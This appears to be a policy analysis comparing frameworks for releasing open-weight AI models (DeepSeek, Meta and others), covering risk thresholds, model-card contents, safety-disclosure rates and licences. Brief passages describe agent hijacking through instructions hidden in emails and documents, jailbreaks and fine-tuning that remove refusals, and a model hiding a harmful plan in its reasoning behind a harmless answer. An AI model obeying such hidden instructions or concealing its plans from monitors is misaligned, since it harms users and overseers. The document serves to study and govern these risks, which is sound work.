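DeepSeek's policy applies to published weights and to the company's own website and API. It lists four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The details here come from press reports about the twelve-page summary that the company published.

DeepSeek compares a candidate with a set of open-weight models and a set of frontier models in each area. It sets a separate level for each area rather than using an overall benchmark ranking, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model could therefore be at L1 for manipulation and L3 for cyberattacks. Because a download contains all of a model's skills, DeepSeek presumably has to base its decision to publish the weights on the model's highest level.

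| Level | How the model compares in a risk area | Reported conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model in the reference set | The model passes the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above that model, but below the frontier reference | A red-line analysis; strict safeguards, preferably ones that still work after publication; a test without guardrails; consideration of a staged release; explicit approval by the ethics committee |
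| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier reference | A red-line analysis that finds a margin of safety between the residual risk and the red line, with the margin documented internally |

程 mentions committee approval only at L2, while Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that L3 models need it too. Yicai Global's version is more plausible, since requiring approval for a weaker model but not for a stronger one would be odd.

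The second disagreement is about whether DeepSeek compares risk or capability. 程 describes L1 models as having lower risk than the strongest open-weight model. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes them as having lower capability on comparable benchmarks, and Yicai Global also refers to capability. The difference matters for a model with modest skills and weak refusals. DeepSeek's own V4 Pro would probably have been L1 by capability, since Concordia AI rated it below the best open-weight models, but its level by risk is less clear because jailbreaks sharply lowered its safety scores.

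For each kind of harm, DeepSeek's evaluators record how severe and likely it is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, and how much the release adds to that risk and to cumulative risk.

The company has set up an AI Technology Ethics Committee to oversee and carry out the policy. The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, according to Yicai Global. Members come from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee may invite outside experts when necessary.

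According to 程, DeepSeek will not go ahead with a release whose residual risk is unacceptable, and will take one or more further measures. The reported L3 rule restricts the publication of weights, and DeepSeek assesses downloads and hosted services separately, so it could presumably still offer the model through its own service if it judged the risk there acceptable.

According to 程, DeepSeek also says it wants to keep publishing weights because of the familiar benefits for research, innovation, outside scrutiny, local control of data and defence. Tse and colleagues had given the same reasons in almost the same words a month earlier.

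### Meta's risk thresholds

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2026, starts from catastrophes the company wants to prevent. Meta works out how each one could happen and tests whether a model could contribute. The framework covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. It applies mainly to models likely to be more capable in one of these areas than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones, and to models trained with at least 10^26 operations.

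Meta first rates a model as though it had no safeguards:

- Moderate or lower: the model could not substantially contribute to any of the scenarios. Meta may deploy it.
- High: deploying the model could substantially contribute to at least one scenario. Meta deploys it only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower.
- Critical: further development could itself substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned form of release. Meta tightens access to the weights and continues development only if the catastrophic risks stay within acceptable levels.

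A model "substantially contributes" if it is a material factor in the outcome. It "uniquely enables" a scenario if it is an essential controlling factor, which is harder to show.

The rating depends on how Meta plans to release the model. For a hosted service, testers consider attackers who use clever prompts. For open weights, testers also consider attackers who train the model further, and they estimate the most it could do by training it in the relevant dangerous skill. The same model could therefore be rated moderate as a hosted service but high if its weights are released.

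Meta's testers begin assessing cybersecurity risk with simple hacking challenges, each with one target and few defences. They give the model ten attempts at each challenge. If it solves fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower. This limit is easier to reach than it sounds, because a model that solves a challenge in only 13% of independent attempts has about a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten.

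Meta provisionally rates a model "high" if it reaches 75% in any category, and does not deploy the model in that form before completing harder tests. Meta confirms the rating if, for example, the model breaks into a realistic company network from start to finish without setting off any alarms, or produces a working attack on a critical flaw in widely used software.

As an example of its safeguard requirements in biology, Meta says a model above the moderate threshold must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% of the time under a typical set of attacks. Anyone who downloads a model can train away its refusals, so for an open release these figures would be informative only if testers measured them after adversarial fine-tuning.

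The safeguards on any open-weight model that Meta rates as high risk would have to withstand attackers who can retrain the model. Outside testers have usually broken such safeguards quickly, so Meta's framework, applied strictly, would keep most high-risk models from open release, although it contains no such ban.

The first version of the framework came out in February 2025. According to Meta's change log, the measure for high-risk models has since changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and the measure for critical models from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". Meta also replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute to" as the main standard for both thresholds. A model can now reach a threshold more easily, but Meta has more freedom to decide how to respond.

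### The rules compared

| Rule | What places a model in a category | When the developer may publish openly | When it may not | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI's matrix | The model's general class and the planned release | With the listed practices; for frontier models, after staged or restricted access | No fixed limit | The developer |
| Concordia AI and Z.AI's zones | Residual risk, including from altered versions | Green zone | Red zone; in the yellow zone, only restricted or staged release | The developer |
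| DeepSeek's levels | Comparison with open-weight and frontier models | L1 after a safety assessment; L2 with further conditions | L3 without a documented margin of safety, or any unacceptable residual risk | An internal ethics committee, above L1 |
| Meta's thresholds | Whether the model could contribute to a defined catastrophe | Moderate or lower; otherwise after safeguards reduce the risk to that level | High or critical, if safeguards are not sufficient | The Chief AI Officer, supported by the Director of Alignment and Risk |

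### An invented model under each rule

In a hypothetical example, the best open-weight model scores 45 on a cyber test and the frontier reference scores 60. The candidate model scores 48 in the form its developer would release and 61 after adversarial fine-tuning.

Neither score clearly places the candidate in a class under Partnership on AI's matrix. The candidate looks like an advanced model at 48, and the developer could publish it with the recommended practices. At 61, it barely passes the frontier in one skill, whereas Partnership on AI reserves the frontier class for models whose general capabilities go significantly beyond the frontier. A cautious developer would start with restricted access, but one that classified the candidate as advanced could publish it immediately.

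Tse and colleagues assess an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could get out of it through fine-tuning, so the relevant score is 61. This score places the model slightly above the frontier, where they recommend the most intensive testing and an outside audit, but it does not determine the model's zone. For the green zone, the developer would have to argue that it is broadly acceptable for everyone to have access to frontier-level hacking skill. If the model has not crossed the cyber red line, yellow is more likely, which means restricted or staged release. If it has, the developer must suspend the release.

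Under DeepSeek's rule, a score of 48 puts the model at L2, because it lies between 45 and 60. DeepSeek could publish it after a red-line analysis, with strict safeguards, a test without guardrails, and the committee's approval. A score of 61 puts the model at L3, and DeepSeek could not publish the weights without a documented margin of safety.

Neither 程 nor TechNode reports which of these scores would decide the level. The test without guardrails does not settle this, because it is different from a test of adversarial fine-tuning. TechNode describes the test without guardrails as one that leaves out the safeguards of DeepSeek's service, to reflect how people could run the downloaded model. Evaluators who ran only this test might see a score near 48 and never learn about the score of 61.

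IT之家's reference to comparable benchmarks could be read as favouring the lower score. If DeepSeek fine-tunes its own model, a fair comparison requires it to fine-tune the others too. It can do that with open-weight rivals, and if the best of them rose from 45 to 58, the candidate's lead would stay at three points. But DeepSeek cannot give closed frontier models the same training because it does not have their weights. The only fully equal comparison at the frontier is therefore the candidate's 48, without fine-tuning, against 60, which leads to L2.

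For a safety decision, 61 is still the better figure to use. A criminal could fine-tune the published candidate as much as they liked but could use the closed frontier model only as its provider allows. Comparing 61 with 60 comes closer to showing what an attacker could do with each model, although it doesn't compare the models on equal terms.

The one-point difference is also too small to base much on. If the score after fine-tuning could be off by two points, the true score might be anywhere from 59 to 63, which could put it above or below the frontier reference. A careful developer would treat the model as L3, because the developer can relax that decision later but cannot recall the weights.

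Under Meta's framework, the rivals' scores of 45 and 60 don't affect the rating. Meta would test the fine-tuned candidate on its own challenges. If the model stayed below 75% in every category, Meta could rate its cyber risk moderate or lower and publish it, even if it were the best open-weight model at hacking. If it passed 75% in one category and then broke into a simulated company network unnoticed, Meta would rate the risk high and could publish the model only with safeguards that work against people who retrain it.

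The scores could, however, affect whether the framework applies at all. With a score of 61, the candidate beats the most advanced models in one of Meta's risk areas, so it counts as frontier AI. With a score of 48, it would count only on other grounds, such as being better than Meta's own earlier models or using enough computation. Meta's definition does not specify whether to make this comparison before or after fine-tuning.

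| Rule | If 48 counts | If 61 counts | Which score the rule uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Open publication with recommended practices | Possibly staged or restricted access first | Neither; the developer chooses a general class |
| Tse and colleagues | Not applicable | Probably yellow: restricted or staged release; red if the model crosses the cyber red line | 61 |
| DeepSeek | L2: open publication after further conditions | L3: no publication without a documented margin | Not specified in press reports |
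| Meta | May fall outside the framework | Falls within the framework; Meta's own tests decide | Neither for the rating; unclear for whether the framework applies |

### Thresholds that move with competitors

DeepSeek's levels depend on other companies' models, so a candidate's level can change even if the candidate doesn't. For example, a candidate with the invented model's score of 61 could change level if DeepSeek waits while its competitors improve.

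| Situation | Best open-weight model | Frontier reference | Candidate | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 45 | 60 | 61 | L3 |
| A closed competitor improves | 45 | 75 | 61 | L2 |
| Another developer publishes a stronger model | 62 | 75 | 61 | L1 |

The last change makes sense because once people can download a model that scores 62, publishing one that scores 61 adds little, at least on this measure.

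The change from L3 to L2 is harder to defend. The candidate still scores 16 points higher than any model people can download, so publishing it would give attackers as much new help as before. Only a closed model has improved, and its operator can watch for misuse. Relaxing the rule would make sense if defenders had already used the new closed model to fix flaws, but DeepSeek's reported levels depend on the score alone.

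The red-line analysis reduces this risk at L2 because DeepSeek must consider how dangerous the model is, not just how it compares with the best open-weight model. The reports mention no such analysis at L1. If the best open-weight model is already dangerous, DeepSeek could release a slightly weaker one without asking whether it crosses a red line. The evaluators do record how much each release adds to cumulative risk, which would help them catch the problem if they act on those records.

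A developer can compare models by running the same test on several of them in a few days, while nobody can directly measure how many attacks a release would cause. Comparing models also keeps developers from holding back those that add no risk beyond what existing models pose.

Meta starts from the catastrophes it wants to prevent, which it argues will change less than the abilities of any particular model. Its scenarios describe harm that nobody could currently cause at the same scale or cost with existing tools and without general-purpose AI, so a competitor's release does not make an outcome more acceptable. Like other pre-AI baselines, this one gets harder to use as it ages.

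A developer could combine the approaches by using comparisons to decide how much testing a model needs, as Tse and colleagues do, and a fixed red line to decide whether to publish it. A competitor's release could then reduce the amount of testing needed, but it could not justify publishing a model that crosses the red line.

### Margins that only the developer sees

At L3, the decision to publish depends on the margin between the residual risk and the red line. According to Yicai Global, DeepSeek must keep traceable written records of this margin, but these are internal. Outsiders will know that the company found the margin sufficient but may not know how large it was.

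In the invented example, suppose DeepSeek's experts set the cyber red line at a score of 75. The candidate's score of 61 leaves a margin of 14 points. If a better fine-tuning method could add ten points, only four would remain. One reviewer might accept that and another might not, and an outsider who sees only the decision cannot tell how much margin the reviewer required. 程 also asks how DeepSeek will quantify the margin and regards this as one of the real tests of the policy.

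Written records are still useful because they make the committee commit to an argument before publication, and investigators can examine them if something goes wrong. DeepSeek also plans to summarize its test results and its reasons for each release in the model card. The summary could include the size of the margin, though the reports do not mention such a requirement.

Meta goes further and promises to publish a "preparedness report" for each frontier release, with test results, safeguards and the reasons for its decision. It may remove details to protect trade secrets or comply with the law, and will explain the removals as far as it safely can. It also keeps the individual steps of its threat scenarios private because it is still working out how to balance transparency with security. Security is a fair reason to withhold instructions for an attack, but it does not justify withholding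 a score, an error range or how far a model is from a threshold, since these would help a reviewer much more than an attacker.

### Red lines drawn by expert judgement

A margin is only as reliable as the red line it is measured from. According to the Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, DeepSeek acknowledges that its red lines rest mainly on the judgement of frontier safety experts and on an international discussion that is only beginning.

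Until developers have common thresholds, every developer, including DeepSeek, has to rely on somebody's judgement. It is better for DeepSeek to acknowledge this than to present a guess as a measurement. Tse and colleagues report that a United Nations scientific panel considers shared, standardised thresholds urgently needed.

But the developer also chooses the experts, so a company that wants to publish a model could, even without being dishonest, end up consulting people who share its view of the risks. It could reduce this danger by asking experts to set the red line before they see the model's results, and by publishing their names, reasoning and disagreements.

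Meta's figures for cybersecurity are easier to check, because an outsider with the same challenges could confirm whether a model solved 75% of them. But experts still had to choose the challenges and the 75% threshold, and the figure alone is a poor measure of harm. Meta uses it only as a low-effort first filter, and the later tests more closely resemble a real attack. Meta gives no comparable figure for scams. Instead, its experts look for the steps that currently hold criminals back and test whether a model could take them over.

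Numbers also go out of date as models and tests change, so Meta does not commit to a fixed set of tests. This is reasonable because an old test can miss a new danger, but the same freedom would let a company replace a test that its model fails. Meta partly addresses this problem by promising to publish and justify each change to its framework, but it can still change individual tests from one model to the next.

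### Who can stop a release

None of the four rules gives anyone outside the company the power to block publication. DeepSeek's committee includes people from the product and operations teams, whose work benefits when a model is released. The committee may invite outside experts, but Yicai Global's report does not say they can vote.

Meta's Chief AI Officer oversees the evaluations, approves deployment, and supervises the Director of Alignment and Risk, who runs the process. Meta's board oversees compliance, a separate governance team reviews risk management, and the company is developing a way for employees to report violations anonymously without retaliation. These internal checks could expose a broken rule but are less suited to correcting a poor judgement that follows the rules.

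Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel raised this objection in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* in September 2025, after OpenAI published gpt-oss. They acknowledged that OpenAI's approach might seem sensible, but criticised the company for using a moving comparison and internal frameworks without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations. Without a common standard, the public had to rely on each company's own assurance that its release was safe.

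DeepSeek's policy shares the weaknesses they described, but it improves on the company's earlier practice. In December 2025, Transformer could not establish whether DeepSeek had tested its V3.2 model for safety at all before release. People can now compare DeepSeek's conduct with written conditions, and plainly ignoring them in a release would damage the company's reputation.

An outside veto would have its own problems. A government with this power might block a foreign competitor or protect a domestic one. A private assessor might depend on the companies it judges, or know less about the model than its developer does. Developers would also lose customers during delays, and the public would have to wait for useful models. Tse and colleagues add that open weights give more people influence over how AI is developed and governed, a benefit that would shrink if one body had to approve every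 release.

These reasons justify limiting a veto to a few releases, but they don't justify leaving every decision to the company that profits from it. DeepSeek's own levels offer a way to choose those releases. An L1 model rarely needs outside approval, while an L3 model is, by the company's measure, at or beyond the frontier in a dangerous skill. For L3 models, DeepSeek could show an outside panel the margin and agree not to publish if the panel objects. It could also get its independent assessment before the decision, rather than afterwards as it did with V4 Pro.

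## Documentation published with the weights

People who download a model can test it themselves, but most will rely on its developer's documentation. The main document is the model card, which describes what the model is, how the developer tested it and where it fails. Some developers add a longer technical report. The guidance is broadly consistent on what these documents should contain, but most developers of open-weight models publish little about safety testing.

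### What each item is for

DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 contains one of the more specific lists. The company promises a model card with every general-purpose model it releases, and a technical report where appropriate. 程 gives the minimum contents:

- the model's name, version, release date and provider;
- its architecture, number of parameters and context length (how much text it can take in at once), and whether it handles text, images or sound;
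- the distribution channels and licence terms;
- intended uses and known limitations;
- a description of the data used in each stage of training, including how DeepSeek handled personal information in it;
- a statement that DeepSeek evaluated the model under its policy, with the risk areas covered, a summary of the results (including outside ones), the main conclusions and the reasons for the release.

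The version matters because developers often give several models nearly the same name. DeepSeek released one V4 Pro in April 2026 and another in August, and test results for the first do not apply to the second. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) used only open-weight models with documented version identifiers, so that other researchers could repeat its tests on the same weights. This is an advantage over closed models, which providers can change without telling anyone, but developers lose it if their model cards name only the model family.

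Readers can use the architecture and size to work out what hardware they need and to estimate how much computation went into training. Thinking Machines states that Inkling uses 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 45 trillion tokens. Multiplying 41 billion by 45 trillion by six gives about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly above the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The estimate is rough, partly because the tokens include images, audio and video.

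The number of parameters can mislead a reader who does not know the architecture. Willison (2026) reports that Z.AI's GLM-5.4 runs one group of layers several times for each token, which makes the network deeper without adding parameters. The usual estimate of compute counts each parameter once per token, so it would be too low for this model.

Companies that build products with the model need to know its intended uses and limitations. A hospital, for example, would want to know whether the developer tested the model's medical advice, and in which languages. A description of the training data helps people look for bias, copyrighted work and personal information. If the developer filtered out dangerous science, the description should also state how much it removed and at which stage, because filtering from the start of training has lasted better than later fixes.

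A company that plans to run the model behind a filter needs test results with safeguards on, while someone estimating what criminals could do with a downloaded copy needs results with safeguards off, preferably after adversarial fine-tuning. The two sets of results can differ widely, as they did for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a score means little unless the model card states which set-up was tested.

If a developer publishes its reasons for releasing a model, outsiders can challenge the decision as well as the measurements. Two developers could measure the same skill and disagree about whether a model with that skill is acceptable to publish. Anyone who finds a dangerous flaw also needs an address to report it to.

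### DeepSeek's list and Partnership on AI's checklist

Partnership on AI's checklist for openly releasing advanced models below the frontier gives documentation advice under several practices, including training data, testing, guidance for downstream developers and incident reports. Some of the items come from its advice to hosting platforms on what to look for in a developer's documents.

| Item | DeepSeek's minimum contents | Partnership on AI's checklist |
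|---|---|---|
| Name, version and date | Required | Not listed |
| Architecture | Required | Hosts should check for it |
| Intended uses and limitations | Required | Recommended |
| Training data | Description, including the handling of personal information | Disclose the sources; consider opening the data to researchers and auditors |
| Evaluation methods | Not listed | Recommended, with the limitations of the tests |
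| Evaluation results | Summary and main conclusions | Recommended, with the steps taken to fix problems |
| Separate results with safeguards on and off | Not listed | Not listed |
| Outside tests | Included in the summary | Independent audits, with records of methods and results |
| Reasons for the release | Required | Not listed |
| Advice on building safely | No specific contents listed | Steps to reduce misuse, and safe development practices |
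| Contact for reports | Promised in the policy, but not listed for the card | Secure channels for reporting incidents |

DeepSeek's list is better at identifying the model and explaining the decision, while Partnership on AI's is stronger on evidence, which matters because a summary of results is hard to judge without the methods. According to 程, DeepSeek could meet its own minimum with a short paragraph naming the risk areas and stating that the results were acceptable. DeepSeek could prevent this by adding the methods and limitations to its list.

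Neither document requires or recommends reporting separate results with safeguards on and off. DeepSeek already requires a test without guardrails before it publishes an L2 model's weights, so reporting that result would take very little extra work.

Many recent models reason at length before they answer, and a model could form a harmful plan while reasoning but give an answer that looks harmless. Tse and colleagues would therefore have the card also state whether extended reasoning is switched on, whether safety monitoring covers all of it or only the final answer, and what risk remains despite the monitoring. For open weights, the downstream developer has to supply the monitoring, so the card should also make clear whether the published test results depended on monitoring.

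They also recommend peer review. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model passed peer review and appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. DeepSeek had already released R1 that January, so the review improved the model's documentation but did not delay or inform its release.

### The Model Openness Framework

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, has a scheme for grading how much of a model its developer has published. The Model Openness Framework, introduced in 2024, divides a release into components, such as weights, code, data and documents, and sorts models into three classes. The main requirements are:

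| Class | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| III: Open Model | Architecture, final weights, evaluation results, a technical report, a model card and a data card |
| II: Open Tooling | Everything in Class III, plus the code for training, running and evaluating the model, and the evaluation data |
| I: Open Science | Everything in Class II, plus a research paper, the training data, the code that prepared the data, and copies of the weights saved during training |

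Each component also needs an open licence suited to it, since a licence written for software may not fit a dataset. A developer who uploads only weights does not reach even Class III, and Class I requires publishing the training data, however good the published code is.

The European Open Source AI Index also grades models component by component. It calls the weights "the most inscrutable component", because nobody can learn how a developer made a model by looking through billions of numbers.

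These schemes mainly help people who want to study, reproduce or build on a model, and are less useful for judging how dangerous it is. A Class I model might come with results in mathematics and translation but none on cyberattacks, while a Class III model might come with thorough safety tests. Publishing evaluation data also counts towards a higher class, but it is a bad idea if the questions and answers would help someone make a weapon.

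Safety tests have been among the least open parts of a release. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) examined 40 prominent language models released between 2019 and 2023. Developers opened up the weights and the code for running the model about half the time, but they mostly withheld the training data and especially the code and data for safety evaluations.

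### How often developers publish safety results

The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for safety results specific to each of 857 models that nine large Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Reuters reported the review in *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, published in The Indian Express.

| Releases | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
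| All models reviewed | 857 | 100% |
| With a published safety result | 31 | 3.6% |
| With a result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| With no safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

That leaves 13 models, which presumably had some disclosure about safety that fell short of a result.

According to Arab48, the researchers recorded each model's release date and licence, and whether its weights were available, then searched model cards, release notes and technical reports. They counted any figure or substantive conclusion on topics such as harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities, but not general claims that the company had evaluated the model or trained it to be safe.

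The method produces a lower rate than some readers would expect. SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions, so a company that released ten sizes and tested only the largest would score 10%. The total also includes 116 research models and, evidently, closed models, so 3.6% is not the rate for open weights alone. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by their rates, because companies name and count versions differently. It also stressed that a company may have run tests without publishing them.

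Even so, counting model sizes separately is reasonable when their risks differ. Thinking Machines, which is not included in the count, released the larger Inkling first and held back the weights of Inkling-Small until it had finished testing that model.

For open weights, the timing of the results is more worrying than the overall rate. Of the 31 models with a result, 22 had none available at launch. If a developer publishes the weights first, outsiders cannot use the result to object before the release.

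SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public test results covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. The firm's counting method is less likely to explain this finding, because it concerns the most capable models, which need the most evidence under the guidance. There were no comparable figures for American developers, so the count cannot show how much the two countries differ. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or model cards for some of their major models.

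*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, argues that most existing evaluation practices were made for closed models and miss risks particular to open ones. It proposes "proportional evaluation" for open-weight models and reviews how developers evaluated 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all of the paper's four criteria (PE1 to PE4), and most met none.

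At least 19 of the 37 families met none of the criteria, and no more than 17 can have met some but not all. A developer might reasonably dispute one criterion, but that would not explain why most families met none. Counting families also avoids counting a model several times because it was released in many sizes. Tse and colleagues cite this work when they advise developers to plan for the altered versions people will make of a model, rather than just borrow tests designed for closed services.

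SemiAnalysis counted any specific safety result, while Paskov and colleagues asked whether the evaluation suited an open-weight model. A developer who published one table of refusal rates could meet SemiAnalysis's standard and still fail the one Paskov and colleagues used. The RAND review ended in April 2026, before Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's policy came out, so it does not show whether the newest releases are better.

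Outside testing does not always fill the gap. In July 2025, CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.AI). It rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT has anonymised most of the results it reports. Anonymous results can show policymakers that a problem exists, but a company choosing a model cannot tell from them which models to avoid.

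### Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

Thinking Machines clearly states the basic facts about Inkling, including its size, the kinds of data it handles and its licence. The company is also candid about the model's purpose, describing it as a good base for customisation and acknowledging that stronger open and closed models exist.

The documentation is weakest on training data. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) found the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American developers, and the separate document on training data even shorter, with "almost nothing of interest in it". According to the two paragraphs he quotes as its best summary, the data came from the open internet, public repositories and third parties, and some of it may be subject to intellectual property rights, which would be true of nearly any large language model. A reader can't learn from them what share of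 the data was scientific or whether the company filtered out dangerous biology.

Thinking Machines named its outside safety testers and gave its reasons for publishing, but it published no safety scores. DeepSeek's list would require little more. Thinking Machines' statement that Inkling adds no meaningful capability might still count as a substantive conclusion under SemiAnalysis's rule. Some of the 31 Chinese models with published results may also have results that nobody can check.

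Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 before SemiAnalysis's cut-off date, so the finding about frontier models applies to it. The company had not published results covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. Much of what the public knows about K3's hacking skills and weak safeguards comes from independent tests by CAISI and AISI.

Moonshot explained more when it announced K3.1 Pro in October. It compared test scores with and without the material on software flaws, which is more useful than a general list of data sources because it shows how a decision about the data affected the scores.

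Willison noted that Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its API first and promised the weights by 4 November. When a hosted model comes out before its weights, the model card should confirm that the published weights are the same as the hosted model's. Otherwise readers cannot be sure that the hosted model's scores apply to the download.

DeepSeek released its August version of V4 Pro more than three months before it published its minimum requirements for the contents of model cards. SemiAnalysis's finding also covers this model, so in mid-September the public had no results from the developer covering all three risk areas. Concordia AI's report on 25 November supplied most of the missing evidence, but not results after adversarial fine-tuning.

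If DeepSeek follows its new policy, the card for its next model will summarize such results and give the reasons for the release on the day the weights become available to download. Readers will be able to check the card for both within minutes.

### What a developer should leave out

Some details of a safety test would help an attacker more than they would help a reader. The clearest examples are expert answers to questions about making weapons, the data testers used to train a model in a dangerous skill, and unfixed software flaws, such as those Z.AI withheld when it announced GLM-5.3.

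The developer can still describe these materials by stating how many questions a test contained, what subjects they covered, who wrote them and how experts scored on them. A developer that filtered its training data can report what share it removed, as O'Brien and colleagues did, without listing the documents.

Keeping test questions private also makes the test useful for longer, because later models may learn published answers during training. But other researchers cannot repeat a private test, so they have to trust the developer's account of it.

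Developers have less reason to keep secret how testers removed a model's refusals, because the methods are already public and cheap. Reporting the type and amount of fine-tuning gives attackers almost nothing new and shows readers how hard the testers tried.

Publishing a high score could attract criminals by showing them which model to download. This risk is real, but developers already advertise such scores. Z.AI reported GLM-5.3's success at finding software flaws as an achievement. Anyone could have measured it after the weights came out, so withholding the figure only from the safety section would protect nobody.

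Developers can show the most sensitive material to a few outside reviewers and publish their conclusions. Partnership on AI warns that outside testing can create risks if it is not managed carefully, so reviewers need secure ways to handle the material. Developers should at least state in the public card that some material was withheld and who has seen it.

### Telling a test report from an assurance

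Readers can start with SemiAnalysis's rule. A statement that a company "conducted extensive safety testing" fails it because it contains no result. A useful report gives a result for a named version of the model and a particular kind of harm.

Readers can also look for what the testers did not do. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning of gpt-oss. It explained that it had reviewed only OpenAI's method for testing whether the model could reach the "High" danger level in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. A reader who knew only that METR had reviewed the tests might have assumed that it approved of the release.

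OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) is also unusually open about disagreement. An appendix lists the reviewers' recommendations that OpenAI implemented and, separately, those it did not adopt, so readers can judge whether a rejected suggestion would have changed the result.

A real test report also explains how the testers got their figures. When CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2, it noted that Z.AI had reported no results on agent hijacking, in which someone takes control of an AI agent by hiding instructions in material it reads. CAISI tried 31 public attacks with four malicious tasks, hiding the instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. It chose the strongest attack for each combination on one set of scenarios and measured its success on another. If CAISI had used the same scenarios for both steps, it would have tended to pick attacks that did well on them by chance,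 and the measured success rate would have been too high.

CAISI also published error bars, which show how much a result might vary by chance. Readers need the number of test requests to judge how precise a refusal rate is. If a model refused 95% of 40 harmful requests, the margin of error is roughly seven percentage points either way, and a rival that scored 90% might be just as safe. With 4,000 requests, the margin is less than one point.

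A model can earn a good safety grade and still be dangerous if it is graded against models that are all easy to misuse. MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, rates models from "Poor" to "Excellent" according to how often their answers break its safety rules. Its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that a good grade means a system appears to pose no more risk than a reference group of available models, within the scope of the test.

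*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting access, documentation and measured behaviour separately. This is especially relevant to open weights, because a developer may present the fact that anyone can inspect the model as evidence that it is safe. Readers still need to know whether anyone has inspected it and what they found.

Readers should be most sceptical of claims that safeguards will last. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, by Qi, Wei and colleagues, warns that tests of durability "can easily mislead audiences" into thinking safeguards are more durable than they are. A developer that claims its model resists fine-tuning should state how many training steps the attackers used, what data they trained on, and whether the attackers were independent.

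## Licences, hosting platforms and duties after publication

Once the weights are public, other people make most of the decisions about a model. They adapt it, host copies, build products on it and run it, usually without asking the developer. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, sets out what each party can still do to reduce risk. It grew out of a workshop that Partnership on AI and GitHub held in April 2024.

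### The chain from developer to user

Srikumar and colleagues list 15 measures and name one or more main actors for each. Developers are a main actor for 12, application builders for six, hosts for five, and adapters (people who fine-tune, merge or compress a model) for only one. But eight of the developers' 12, such as testing and filtering data, have to happen before or at publication.

| Actor | Practical duties once the weights are out | Main limit |
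|---|---|---|
| Developer | Watch for misuse, take in reports, follow a plan for incidents and withdrawal, report publicly on use | Cannot see or stop private use |
| Adapter | Test the altered model again, preserve its safeguards, pass on guidance and licence terms | May know little about how the original was made |
| Host | Moderate models, act on reports, enforce its terms, stop hosting dangerous models | Cannot reach copies people have downloaded |
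| Application builder | Add filters suited to the product, monitor its use, suspend abusive users | Controls only its own product |

Several parties, for example, share the duty to address sexual images made without consent. The developer screens the training data, and those who adapt the model add filters. Hosting platforms act against models made to produce such images, application builders detect the images and let users report them, and social networks limit their spread.

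The team seems to assign adapters too little responsibility, since adapters can remove a model's refusals or weaken them by accident. It does give them a supporting role in seven other measures and expects that they may need closer attention from policymakers.

One company can have several roles. A host that also runs models for its users can monitor them much as an application builder would. With a closed model, one company often fills all of these roles, so it is clearer who is responsible for harm. Tse and colleagues say it is unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies a published model to cause harm, although EU law treats some of those who modify models as providers.

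Srikumar and colleagues also distinguish misuse, which is deliberate, from reckless use by people who are misguided or badly informed. Most measures available after publication, including licences, work better against reckless use than against misuse.

### Permissive licences and licences that forbid listed uses

Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT let anyone use, alter and sell a model, as long as they keep the licence text with it. OpenAI chose Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss, and tianpan.co's *Open-Weight Licenses Are a Compliance Minefield Your Team Hasn't Mapped* (2026) lists DeepSeek V4 and recent Qwen text models as permissively licensed.

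Other licences forbid particular uses. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 includes an acceptable-use policy, and Google's Gemma models come with a list of prohibited uses. Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs, forbid harmful uses and generally require anyone who shares an altered version to keep the restrictions, according to *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026).

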